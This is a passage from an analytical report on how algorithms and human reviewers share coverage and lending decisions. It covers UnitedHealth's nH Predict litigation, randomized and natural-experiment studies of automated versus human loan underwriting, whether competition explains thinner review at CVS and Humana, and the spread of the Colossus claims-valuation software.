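A January 2022 presentation bears more directly on nH Predict. It included a sample patient whose care coordinator used the software, while the patient was still in hospital, "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". This suggests that staff used nH Predict to help choose where a patient should go, as well as to plan her discharge. That is consistent with Druga's account that staff ran the reports for admission requests until May 2023, but harder to reconcile with her description of nH Predict as a planning aid. However, one slide doesn't show how coordinators worked in practice or whether medical directors accepted their suggestions.

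In April 2022, naviHealth also told the employees who took calls from hospitals and nursing facilities not to "guide providers" or give them answers to its questions. This could have led to refusals of valid requests if callers didn't know which facts mattered. The instruction could also have been a reasonable precaution, since coaching callers toward approval would make their answers less reliable.

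### What could explain the rise in refusals

These findings do not show that an algorithm refused anyone. The company says medical directors still signed every refusal made on medical grounds. The subcommittee's staff acknowledge that the refusals could reflect either predictive technology or human discretion, and say the figures are troubling either way.

The 22.7% refusal rate is a poor measure of nH Predict's effect. According to Druga, the software covers only skilled nursing facilities, while the 22.7% also includes requests for more intensive care in rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of nursing-facility requests, so it must have refused other post-acute requests much more often. If nursing facilities accounted for 60% of requests, for example, it would have refused about 38% of the rest.

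If the same assumption holds for every year, nursing facilities would account for about half of the increase in the overall post-acute rate since 2019, when it was 8.7%. Other policies or tools must explain the rest, so the ninefold increase for nursing facilities is the figure most relevant to the lawsuit.

The timing somewhat supports the patients' case. NaviHealth took over in mid-2019, and refusals for nursing facilities rose sharply in the following years. CVS's refusal rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same period, which makes an industry-wide cause, such as a change in patients' needs after the pandemic, less likely. But a stricter contractor could have raised refusals even without an algorithm.

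The change in May 2023 offers a better test, because naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests but kept reviewing the requests. If the reports had been causing many refusals, the refusal rate should have fallen soon afterwards, compared with the rate at insurers that didn't use naviHealth. The rate evidently didn't fall to its 2019 level, since naviHealth refused 14% of nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's June 2024 sample. That sample included other insurers' members, so it is only a rough guide to UnitedHealthcare. It suggests that the reports were not the main cause of admission refusals, or that staff had become stricter and stayed so after the reports stopped.

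This test wouldn't settle the question for patients already in a facility. Coordinators still use nH Predict during facility stays, and most of the patients named in the lawsuit lost coverage partway through theirs.

### The lawsuit after the 2025 ruling

The families of two patients who had died filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken entered hospital in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle, and later had physical therapy in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth accepts these facts, as well as that it stopped covering his care and that someone appealed on his behalf. The two sides disagree about how the company reached its decision.

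In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let them continue with claims for breach of contract and the related failure to deal with them in good faith. Their plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" decide on coverage, so the remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise when it used nH Predict. In June 2025, he confirmed that the case concerns only breaches of those documents.

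This makes the case narrower than much of the public debate about it. The patients could win or lose depending on whether the software or clinicians made the refusals, regardless of how many were medically correct. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed more therapy, or how often UnitedHealthcare's refusals were wrong.

In the Cigna case, a judge held that a doctor's signature alone did not satisfy a similar promise. The question is harder for nH Predict because Cigna's PxDx system marked individual claims for refusal, whereas nH Predict produces a number of days, which a clinician could treat as anything from background information to an instruction. Evidence about pressure matters because it would help show how clinicians treated the number.

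UnitedHealth first tried to limit the search for evidence by asking to begin with the named patients and seek an early judgment on their claims. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). The two sides then spent months disputing which documents the company had to produce.

### The order to produce documents

Elkins sided largely with the patients in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9. She required UnitedHealth to produce:

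- documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- documents on the purchase of naviHealth that concern post-acute care claims or the savings UnitedHealth expected on them;
- performance evaluations, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations;
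- records of the company's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members;
- names and contact details of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients.

She also ordered the company to produce its post-acute care policies from 2017 onward, because changes in its practices after it adopted nH Predict could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. UnitedHealth did not have to produce documents about its overall profits or about its practices at the kinds of facilities where naviHealth doesn't use the software.

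The company had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors can refuse care. Elkins disagreed and called documents about coordinators "directly relevant". Her decision fits how naviHealth works, since a medical director normally sees a case only after another employee has referred it. But it was a ruling about evidence, and she expressly postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

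UnitedHealth had already agreed to provide documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused. These would rule out a bonus for each refusal, but not a bonus based on the average length of patients' stays, which could also reward refusals.

The discipline records may also be less informative than they seem. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, states in another declaration that managers' notes are not part of the company's personnel records. Those records generally leave out informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal, and may show only a code such as "voluntary" or "involuntary". If a manager told a coordinator in conversation to stay closer to the projection, her file might not mention it. A lack of formal discipline would therefore be only modest evidence that staff were free to disagree.

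The court first gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. The company said the volume and complexity of the records made this impossible, and the court extended the deadline to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The court then granted another short extension (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

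### The September 2026 answer and the trial schedule

UnitedHealth restated its position on September 4 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It denies that it handed decisions to nH Predict, that staff had to follow the software and that it punished those who didn't. It says it acted lawfully, in good faith and within industry standards. It also argues that patients' circumstances differ too much for the court to hear their claims together.

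The main addition is a defense called the filed-rate doctrine, under which customers generally can't recover damages by arguing that they should have paid less than a price a company filed with its regulator. UnitedHealth raised it because the patients claim, among other things, that they overpaid for their insurance. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), members paid for the claims review process they were promised and would have paid less if they had known the company would use nH Predict instead. The patients objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defense far too late.

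To calculate the overpayment, the patients' experts would have to estimate how much of a premium pays for human review. The patients have asked for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare each year, which contain the calculations behind its premiums. The bids could show whether the company expected to spend less on nursing-home care and used the savings to reduce its prices. If it did, they would also be evidence on whether competition reduces human review.

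The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent other members. UnitedHealth must respond by March 4, 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Pressure on staff will matter when the court decides whether the patients can represent other members. A company-wide rule that coordinators must follow the projection would affect all the patients in a similar way, while scattered decisions by individual coordinators would support UnitedHealth's argument for separate cases.

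### The similar case against Humana

Humana members filed a similar lawsuit over nH Predict in Kentucky in December 2023. Humana has used naviHealth since 2017, but the subcommittee's staff could not determine how much Humana may use predictive technology to refuse requests. Comparing the two cases could help separate naviHealth's influence from the insurer's. If naviHealth's coordinators had the same targets for both companies, the pressure probably came from naviHealth. If only those handling UnitedHealthcare's patients had strict targets, UnitedHealthcare is the more likely source.

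### Documents that would show whether staff could disagree

Four kinds of records would do much to show whether naviHealth's staff were free to depart from the software. An examiner could ask any insurer or lender for the same kinds.

- Targets: the written target for each year, the level at which managers applied it and the reports they used to track it. A target for each coordinator would support the patients' account, especially if managers questioned only the stays that ran over. A target for the company's total forecast would support UnitedHealth's.
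- Bonus rules: the formula for coordinators and their managers as well as for medical directors. The examiner should look for any payment that depends on length of stay, on matching the projection or on savings in post-acute care, because a manager with such a bonus may put pressure on staff who have none.
- Override approvals: every case in which a coordinator wanted to go past the projected date, with the name of anyone who had to agree and the result. If she needed permission to extend a stay but not to refer it early for a possible refusal, the procedure itself favored shorter stays. Frequent extensions that needed no permission would be good evidence of freedom.
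- Discipline records: warnings, performance plans and dismissals, together with managers' notes and messages. Where the reasons are missing, the examiner can still compare how often coordinators left involuntarily. If 12 of the 100 whose patients most often stayed past the projection lost their jobs, against four of 100 others with similar patients and experience, the company would have to explain the difference.

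## Comparing human and automated lending decisions

Letting human reviewers overrule the software helps borrowers only if the reviewers decide better than the software. Lending is a good place to test this because a loan's repayment record eventually shows whether approving it was a mistake. Refused applicants have no such record, so most of the evidence concerns loans that lenders made.

### Upstart's automation figure

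In its August results, Upstart (2026) described more than 90% of its loans as fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". This figure leaves out people who got no loan and, for some products, the steps after approval. It also excludes Cash Line, a credit line that borrowers can draw on repeatedly. More than 100 banks and credit unions use the platform, but because the figure covers only intervention by Upstart, any work their own employees do on a loan doesn't count.

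The automated share of loans has stopped rising. It was 91% in the second quarter of 2026 and 92% a year earlier, while the number of loans grew by half to about 558,000. People still handled the other 9%, or roughly 50,000 loans in the quarter.

The figure also doesn't show how good the decisions were. Upstart expects most of the personal loans it arranged between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and those from the last quarter of 2024, to earn less than their target returns. Human underwriters might have done better or worse with the same applicants, and it would take a direct comparison to find out.

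### A car lender that assigned applications at random

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares human and automated decisions at one of the ten largest US car lenders. In 2013 the lender introduced software that could decide applications without a person, but it kept its human underwriters. It assigned each application to the software or an underwriter at random, with even odds. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced some 140,000 loans.

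The loans that the software underwrote earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. An earlier presentation, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams' *Rise of the Machines* (2021), gives the underlying numbers. Profit was 26.4% on the loans people underwrote and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's. The default rate was 1.6 points lower on the software's loans. Combined with the 6.8% relative difference, this implies that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so these were risky borrowers.

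People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software's advantage grew as loans became riskier and more complex. Jansen and colleagues defined a complex loan as one whose default is hard to predict. Among borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts, the software's profit advantage was about 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. This counts against the common view that lenders should automate the easy cases and give the hard ones to people. A file with an old bankruptcy, an irregular income and several other debts may be hard mainly because it requires weighing many numbers at once, which statistical models do well.

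Part of the gap came more from the underwriters' incentives than from their judgment. Car dealers usually send an application to several lenders, and an underwriter wins the loan by offering better terms than the others. This lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win loans therefore had a reason to favor risky borrowers just below that limit, because she could still offer them a competitive rate.

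The loans just below 125% fit this explanation. In this range, human underwriters approved borrowers with weaker credit records and gave a discount that was another 0.27 percentage points larger. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate about 8 points lower and a profit 7.5 points higher.

A lender could address this problem by changing what it rewards, without replacing its underwriters. The experiment compares software with people working under one lender's incentives, so underwriters at other lenders might do better. It also compares software alone with people alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a person reviews the software's proposed decision.

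### What the car borrowers gained and lost

The software's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. On a five-year, $15,000 loan, a rise from 18% to 18.44% would cost the borrower about $3.60 a month, or $216 in all, which is 1.4% of the loan. If the profit figures are also shares of the amount lent, higher rates could account for up to half of the lender's 2.7-point gain, though probably less, since some borrowers default or repay early.

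Borrowers benefited from the lower default rate, because someone who defaults can lose her car as well as damage her credit record. But the software also approved fewer loans, as Gao, Yi and Zhang note in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (2024). Some of the people it turned down would have defaulted, while others would have repaid and had to borrow elsewhere. The experiment can't show how many people were in each group. The underwriters' behavior near the 125% line reduced the lender's profit, but it also gave some risky borrowers cheaper credit.

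### Ending a review rule for risky mortgages

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) is a US government agency that insures mortgages, so it bears much of the loss when a borrower defaults. Lenders must run most applications through its algorithm, the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, which returns "accept" or "refer". If the result is "refer", a human underwriter gathers more documents and decides, which can take several weeks.

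In April 2013 the FHA began sending every borrower with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income to manual underwriting. It dropped this minimum review rule in August 2016, which let the Scorecard accept these borrowers directly. A person still underwrote the applications it didn't accept, so the change is evidence of what happens when software alone approves risky loans, but not when software alone refuses people.

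The change affected approvals quickly. Beforehand, 8% to 9% of mortgages to borrowers with scores below 620 had debt payments above 43% of income. The share reached 23% within two months and nearly 37% within five. It didn't jump among borrowers with higher scores, whom the rule had never covered.

Some of this growth came from people who would have borrowed anyway. Under the old rule, a couple whose payments would have come to 45% of their income might have chosen a cheaper house to stay at 43%. Loans therefore bunched just below the line. To separate such borrowers from new ones, Gao and colleagues estimated how many loans low-score borrowers would have taken at each debt ratio d if the rule had stayed:

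E(d) = L₀(d) + [H₁(d) − H₀(d)]

L and H are the numbers of loans at ratio d to low-score and high-score borrowers. Each is counted per 1,000 loans that the same group took at ratios of 35% or less, where the rule had no visible effect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. For example, suppose that at a ratio of 50%, the low-score group took 20 loans before the change, and the high-score group went from 100 to 110. The expected number for the low-score group after the change is then 30, its original 20 plus the high-score group's increase of 10. If the low-score group took 130, the extra 100 count as an effect of dropping the rule.

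This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Gao and colleagues checked this by running the same calculation for August 2015, when the rule did not change, and found no significant effect.

Dropping the rule increased lending to low-score borrowers across all ratios above 35% by about 10.3% on net. Loans between 35% and 43% fell by 8.6% of the expected total, mostly because borrowers moved above 43%, but growth above 43% more than offset this.

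About 12% of low-score borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years, as did about 14% of those who also had high debts. Gao and colleagues found no statistically significant change in these rates after August 2016. The result was the same over three and four years, and in the counties where unemployment rose most.

The gains were uneven. Lending grew by about 10% among White borrowers and 1% among Black borrowers, and by about 12% among higher-income borrowers and 3% among lower-income ones. In Gao and colleagues' model, differences in how readily lenders approved loans explain 34% to 50% of these gaps, and differences in demand explain the rest.

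Lending may have grown partly because the review rule had made lenders afraid of being held liable. If an FHA borrower defaults, the agency may look for underwriting mistakes and hold the lender liable, and an approval from the agency's own algorithm gives the lender some protection. Banks increased this lending more than nonbank lenders did, which fits this explanation if banks worry more about regulators. The rule may then have worked partly by discouraging lenders from approving risky loans, whatever their underwriters thought of the borrowers. A shortage of underwriters is a less likely explanation, because lending grew more where lenders were less busy.

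Nancy Wallace of the Haas School of Business praised the study's methods at a conference but questioned its interpretation. In her discussion, *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Wallace, 2024), she argued that it is difficult to separate the effects of ending manual underwriting from those of this particular algorithm's properties. She also pointed to missing data on fees. Gao and colleagues found no change in interest rates on the high-debt loans, but borrowers may still have paid more if lenders charged higher fees.

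### The partial return to manual underwriting in 2019

In March 2019 the FHA ordered lenders to resume underwriting many of these loans manually. The order was meant to reduce the credit risk in the FHA's portfolio, according to *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* (Brooks, 2019).

The study found little change in default among loans with similar scores and debt ratios, but the agency was worried about total risk. If 120 of 1,000 low-score loans fall seriously behind, then with 10.3% more loans and the same 12% rate, about 132 will. The number rises further if borrowers move to higher debt ratios, where more of them get into trouble. The insurer can therefore end up with more bad loans even if the algorithm judges each loan as well as a person would.

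The 2019 order covered only some of the borrowers in the old category, and Gao and colleagues describe its effect on lending volume as small. Their main comparison covers loans made up to August 2017, so it can't show whether the return to manual underwriting prevented defaults. If the FHA's aim was to insure fewer risky loans, it could also have set the algorithm to accept fewer of them. Manual underwriting is better than a stricter algorithm only if underwriters can tell which risky borrowers will repay.

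### Letting people adjust the algorithm's answer

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of giving lenders a small amount of discretion. They studied 428 trade creditors, which are companies that let business customers pay later. All of them received credit scores and recommended credit limits from the same software, but a random half also got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit.

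The companies with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But the reduction in credit risk came only from very obscure customers, private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference. Where several creditors competed for the same customer, credit risk got worse, but the companies with the slider also won more future orders, so they may have accepted the extra risk on purpose. The experiment was short, and Costello and colleagues couldn't observe each company's goals.

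In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran an experiment with loan applications to study when people should disagree with an algorithm. They gave evaluators either limited or rich information about applicants, and either showed or hid the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together outperformed either alone in all four combinations, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

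The algorithm was already accurate, so the gain came from a small number of corrections. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Lu, explains that evaluators corrected the algorithm best when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. The corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. When evaluators disagreed too often, their decisions got worse.

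This is some of the little evidence on people whom an algorithm would have refused. It supports human review, but only of a narrow kind, in which the reviewer can see why the algorithm reached its answer and usually accepts it.

### A Chinese lender that brought loan officers back

At a small-business lender in China, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have decided whether to follow the AI's recommendations. The lender changed course partly because a new cap on interest rates prevented it from charging risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses. It was also looking for new kinds of customers as competition increased.

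*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. An officer typically met the applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

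Borrowers got larger, longer and cheaper loans, and the lender earned slightly more, by an average of about 0.2% of the amount lent. This figure leaves out the officers' pay and assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. The officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, so the average is a poor guide to whether a particular review is worthwhile.

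Officers added more value when they recorded information the AI didn't have, such as an explanation for a lawsuit, the prospects of the business or a promise of help from the family. They added less when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working during the busiest hours. They also did worse when they asked again for hard data that the AI had already processed.

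In July 2024 the lender began evaluating officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. Information from the meetings then improved decisions more, and conflicts of interest did less damage. But tiredness from overloaded schedules and distrust of the AI did more harm than before.

### Unequal treatment by people and by algorithms

Discretion also lets people treat similar applicants differently. The hometown result suggests favoritism, and the bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment overrode even a fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Changing how the work is designed can change such behavior. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that, at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators who received both more information and the machine's explanations showed less gender bias and predicted repayment better.

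Removing people from lending decisions doesn't make the results equal, as the FHA's experience shows. Lenders' models learn from past data, which may reflect earlier unequal treatment. Wallace warns that newer algorithms may rate some groups of borrowers as riskier than older methods did. Gao and colleagues suggest that Black and lower-income borrowers gained less partly because historical data contain less information about these groups.

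A lender can find out where a gap in approval rates between groups arises by recording the software's proposal before anyone changes it. If the software proposes to approve 60% of applicants in each of two similar groups, and the final rates are 62% and 55%, the loan officers created the gap. If the proposals already differ by that much, the lender has to examine the model and its data. Lenders that keep only the final decision can't tell whether the gap came from the software or the loan officers.

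### Why some car lenders keep underwriters

Car lenders have not generally replaced underwriters with software, which suggests that software doesn't have a clear advantage everywhere. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) used loan-level data that lenders must file with the US securities regulator. It found that Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automated decisions, while Nissan's finance company underwrote more than half of its loans manually and Fifth Third Bank underwrote all of its loans manually. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022.

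Khoei suggests several reasons. Underwriters can work with dealers and handle complicated packages of loans and insurance, and some lenders think people cope better than automated systems when the economy changes suddenly. The pandemic made it possible to test that last idea.

At Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of an automated decision jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below these scores, who were otherwise much alike. Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans defaulted at similar rates. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted more often, by an estimated 14.3 percentage points over three years.

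The direction of that result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The estimate applies only to borrowers whose treatment depended on being just above or below the cutoff score, and it magnifies a small difference between the two sides. A broader comparison gives a more plausible figure, with default within three years rising by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people. These lenders differ in other ways, but the increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

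The underwriters seem to have become more cautious, making smaller and shorter loans. They may have realized that relief programs had temporarily raised people's credit scores, or expected layoffs in certain industries. The models kept approving loans on much the same terms until lenders had enough new repayment data to update them, and the gap between the two later narrowed. The underwriters' caution helped lenders avoid losses, but it also reduced credit for some people who would have repaid.

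Lenders that used both software and human underwriters moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people during the pandemic. Their underwriters were already busy, and training new ones takes a long time. A lender that has dismissed its underwriters can't easily bring them back when a crisis starts.

### Which loans a person should still see

The evidence gives little reason to require human review of an ordinary small loan when the lender has verified the data and the applicant is well above the cut-off. People did no better than software on simple cases in the car-loan experiment, and borrowers may end up paying for each review.

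Risk or complexity alone is also a weak reason to send a case to a human reviewer. The car lender's underwriters did worst on such loans, and Gao and colleagues found no significant change in default rates after the FHA stopped requiring manual underwriting for risky mortgages. A reviewer is more useful when she can get information the model lacks, such as when a business has no public accounts, an applicant has almost no credit history, a lawsuit has an innocent explanation, or documents disagree with each other. She should also see cases in which the reasons for the model's decision conflict.

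Refusals are harder to judge because few studies follow the people refused. Apart from any right to human review under European credit-scoring law, the case for review is strongest when an applicant is close to the cut-off, where a small correction can change the result, or offers new information. A lender could test this by approving a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly refuse and comparing their repayment with its reviewers' predictions. If the reviewers can't identify who will repay, there is little point in having them review more refusals.

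Lenders to riskier borrowers also have a reason to keep some experienced underwriters working in normal times, because these underwriters can take over more applications when a sudden change makes past data misleading. They need regular cases to stay in practice, and their pay needs to depend on whether loans are repaid as well as on how many they approve.

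## Testing whether competition is the cause

Competition on cost thins human review if a firm reviews fewer cases, or reviews them less carefully, because its rivals do or might. Thinner review has at least four other possible explanations, each of which predicts a somewhat different pattern. The software may decide better than people, any profit-seeking firm may find that review costs more than it earns, a public payment system may reward refusals, or the number of cases may have outgrown the staff.

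| Explanation | Across firms | Across markets | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition on cost | Rivals end up with similarly thin review, whoever owns them | Thinner review where more firms compete | Review thins after a cheaper rival arrives, and prices fall |
| Better software | Firms with the most accurate software cut most | No link to the number of rivals | Review thins after the software improves, and wrongful refusals don't increase |
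| Profit-seeking | For-profit firms review less than nonprofits | Firms without rivals cut too | Review thins when automation gets cheaper, and profits rise |
| Public payment system | Firms on a fixed payment refuse more than firms paid in other ways | Similar wherever the payment rules are the same | Refusals change when the payment rules change |
| Workload | Thinnest review where each reviewer has most cases | Follows the local volume of cases | Review thins in a surge and recovers after hiring |

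More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a fixed payment may make refusing care profitable, while competition makes it harder for an insurer to give up that profit. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) calls the incentive to refuse care a central concern about fixed payments.

Private Medicare plans have received fixed payments since 1985, and insurers have wanted profit for at least as long, so neither can by itself explain why UnitedHealthcare's refusals for nursing facilities rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022. Something else must have changed, and a new contractor or cheaper software could explain the rise just as well as competition could.

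### CVS's search for savings before its 2022 bid

Medicare Advantage insurers compete partly through bids. By the first Monday in June, each insurer tells the government what it would charge to cover standard Medicare benefits the following year. If the bid is below a benchmark the government sets for the area, the insurer receives part of the difference and must spend it on extra benefits or lower costs for members. An insurer that expects to pay for fewer days in nursing facilities can therefore bid lower and make its plans more attractive.

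On April 21, 2021, a CVS vice president told colleagues that she had to find $19.5 million in savings for the company's Medicare business in 2022 and needed ideas by the middle of the next week. Another employee, who had been in a meeting with her, wrote, "They need the moves fast for their bid." The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained these emails. The idea with the largest savings was Post-Acute Analytics, an outside company's AI system that monitored patients in nursing facilities so that CVS could spend less on their care.

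CVS at first expected the system to save $10 million to $15 million over three years. By November 2021, it was forecasting $77.3 million over three years. Much of this increase may reflect a larger program. CVS started in Ohio and Kentucky, was planning by July to cover its whole Medicare division, and had approved the system in 16 states by late 2022. The forecasts don't show that savings per patient rose, or that CVS achieved the savings it predicted. CVS ended the program in 2023.

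These emails are the most direct link between competition and care in the Senate documents, but the link is weak. The passages that the subcommittee's staff quote don't mention any rival's premiums or benefits, and an insurer without rivals would also have to bid and would also want to spend less. The $19.5 million target was also small compared with what CVS already saved by refusing care. Using a company presentation from October 2022, the staff estimate that CVS saved about $1.1 billion by refusing inpatient stays for Medicare Advantage members.

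In March 2022, CVS shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often, because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward". Between 2019 and 2022, the number of requests for post-acute care that CVS subjected to prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%. An insurer saves money when a review ends in a refusal, so pressure to cut costs can increase the number of reviews even as it reduces the care taken over each one.

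CVS also planned for its reviewers to handle more requests. In January 2019, it expected requests in its Medicare division to grow by 16% that year while the reviewing team shrank from 242 people to 220, which meant about 28% more requests per reviewer. These requests were mostly for surgery and other procedures rather than nursing-facility stays, and CVS was developing software to approve some of them automatically. Still, the plan counts against the idea that the work just outgrew the staff, because CVS expected the extra requests and chose to have fewer reviewers.

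### Humana's training sessions and star ratings

Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations connects the increase with two training sessions in November and December 2021, each with more than 120 reviewers. Similar sessions in 2020 had involved only seven reviewers. In both 2021 sessions, the correct answer to the sample case was a refusal. The December slides also stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention".

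The 54% figure overstates the change, because Humana's refusal rate had fallen during the pandemic, when the company suspended some prior authorization requirements. The 2022 rate was only 7% above the 2019 rate. The training may have contributed, but a return to normal after the pandemic would explain much of the increase. The slides reflected commonly used medical guidelines, and Humana had trained staff on other cases in which the right answer was to approve.

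Some of the training materials suggested hospice as an alternative to these hospitals. Traditional Medicare pays for hospice, so the insurer has a reason to suggest it with or without rivals. However, the guidelines Humana used required reviewers to consider hospice and other palliative care. Some Humana reviewers objected to mentioning it in refusal letters, and in 2022 the company made the wording optional.

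Competition for members is easier to see in Humana's concern about its star ratings, which help people choose a plan. A training presentation told staff that Humana's rating depended partly on how often the independent contractor overturned its refusals. Humana could protect its rating by reviewing requests more carefully, reversing refusals when patients appealed, or writing refusals that were easier to defend. In December 2019, a lead medical director recommended new wording for refusal letters partly because it would help Humana "uphold a denial on appeal". The new wording was clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately, so it may have helped patients too.

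### How Colossus spread among motor insurers

A better example of rivals adopting the same software is Colossus, which estimates how much a motor insurer should pay for pain and suffering after an accident. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, describes how it spread. Mark Romano had been Allstate's leading Colossus expert, but he was writing for an advocacy group that wanted tighter regulation.

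Colossus began in 1988, when an Australian government insurer that was losing money asked a software company to help it reduce claims payments. The results led other insurers to ask for licenses. In the United States, Allstate was the first to test Colossus, and USF&G was the first to use it. Other insurers became interested after the trade press reported that USF&G was saving large sums. Romano and Hunter list 32 insurers that were using Colossus or had used it. In 2012, Hunter said that more than half of the 20 largest US car and property insurers used it, according to Computerwoche's *Consumer group*.

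Before insurers had such software, an adjuster valued an injury mainly from experience. With Colossus, she enters the injuries, treatment and prognosis, using about 600 injury codes. The program applies some 10,000 rules to score the injury's severity in points, then converts the points into dollars. It recommends a range, with the bottom usually 20% below the top. The adjuster still enters medical bills and lost wages, and decides how much the injured person was to blame.

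The insurer controls how the program converts points to dollars, and updates the conversion by "tuning" the program to recent settlements. This lets it lower its offers on thousands of claims without instructing any adjuster. If the top of the range for an injury is $10,000 and the insurer tunes the program 20% lower, the top becomes $8,000 for every similar injury in that region. Romano and Hunter also report that insurers could hire less experienced adjusters. Colossus could therefore thin out human review by giving adjusters less freedom and by requiring less expertise.

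Repeated tuning could lower payments further. Suppose an insurer always sets the top of the range at the average of recent settlements, and its adjusters settle for 95% of the top on average. If nothing else changes, each round of tuning lowers the top by 5%, and after ten rounds it is about 40% lower. Inflation and settlements above the range would push the top up.

The spread of Colossus resembles the earlier table of two competing insurers, in which one firm cuts its costs and the other follows. Insurers have a strong incentive to keep injury payments low because the injured person is often the other driver, who didn't choose the insurer and can't switch to another. Low payments therefore lose the insurer few customers, while lower premiums win it new ones. Allstate redesigned its claims process in the 1990s after comparing itself with its rivals and finding that its injury payments were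 growing faster than the industry's.

Other explanations also fit the evidence. The vendor advertised savings of about 20%, which would appeal even to an insurer with no competitors. The software may also have made payments more consistent, which Romano and Hunter accept as a legitimate aim. Profit for shareholders is probably not the whole explanation, because the list of users includes several mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders.

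Rivals may even have cooperated. Romano and Hunter describe annual meetings at which insurers that used Colossus exchanged information, and sessions where they agreed with the vendor on changes to injury codes and severity values, which Romano and Hunter call collusion. If competition drove insurers to adopt Colossus, much of the savings should have gone into lower premiums, whereas if they were cooperating to pay less on claims, more should have remained as profit. Romano and Hunter show that insurers expected savings and that some achieved them, but not how the savings were divided between premiums and profit.

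### The 2010 agreement with Allstate

Claims Journal (2010) reported that Allstate agreed that year to pay $10 million to 45 states after an 18-month examination of its use of Colossus. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) contains the full agreement. Allstate used Colossus for about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90% of those within a set range.

An experienced employee, whom Allstate called an evaluation consultant, set the range after reviewing the file and consulting the adjuster, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that adjusters followed the software nine times in ten. The examiners found no rule requiring staff to settle within a range of the Colossus value, and they identified no company-wide underpayment. They had data on nearly 2 million claims but didn't read individual claim files, and therefore made no finding on whether Allstate had underpaid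 any particular person.

Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, and to supervise and audit the software's tuning more closely. It also promised not to reward adjusters or evaluation consultants for settling above or below the software's valuation, and not to require settlements based solely on that valuation. CLM, a claims-industry publication, reports that regulators wanted Colossus to be a guide rather than a "controlling factor", and thought regional managers had too much freedom to retune it. So the software had shifted some discretion from adjusters to their managers.

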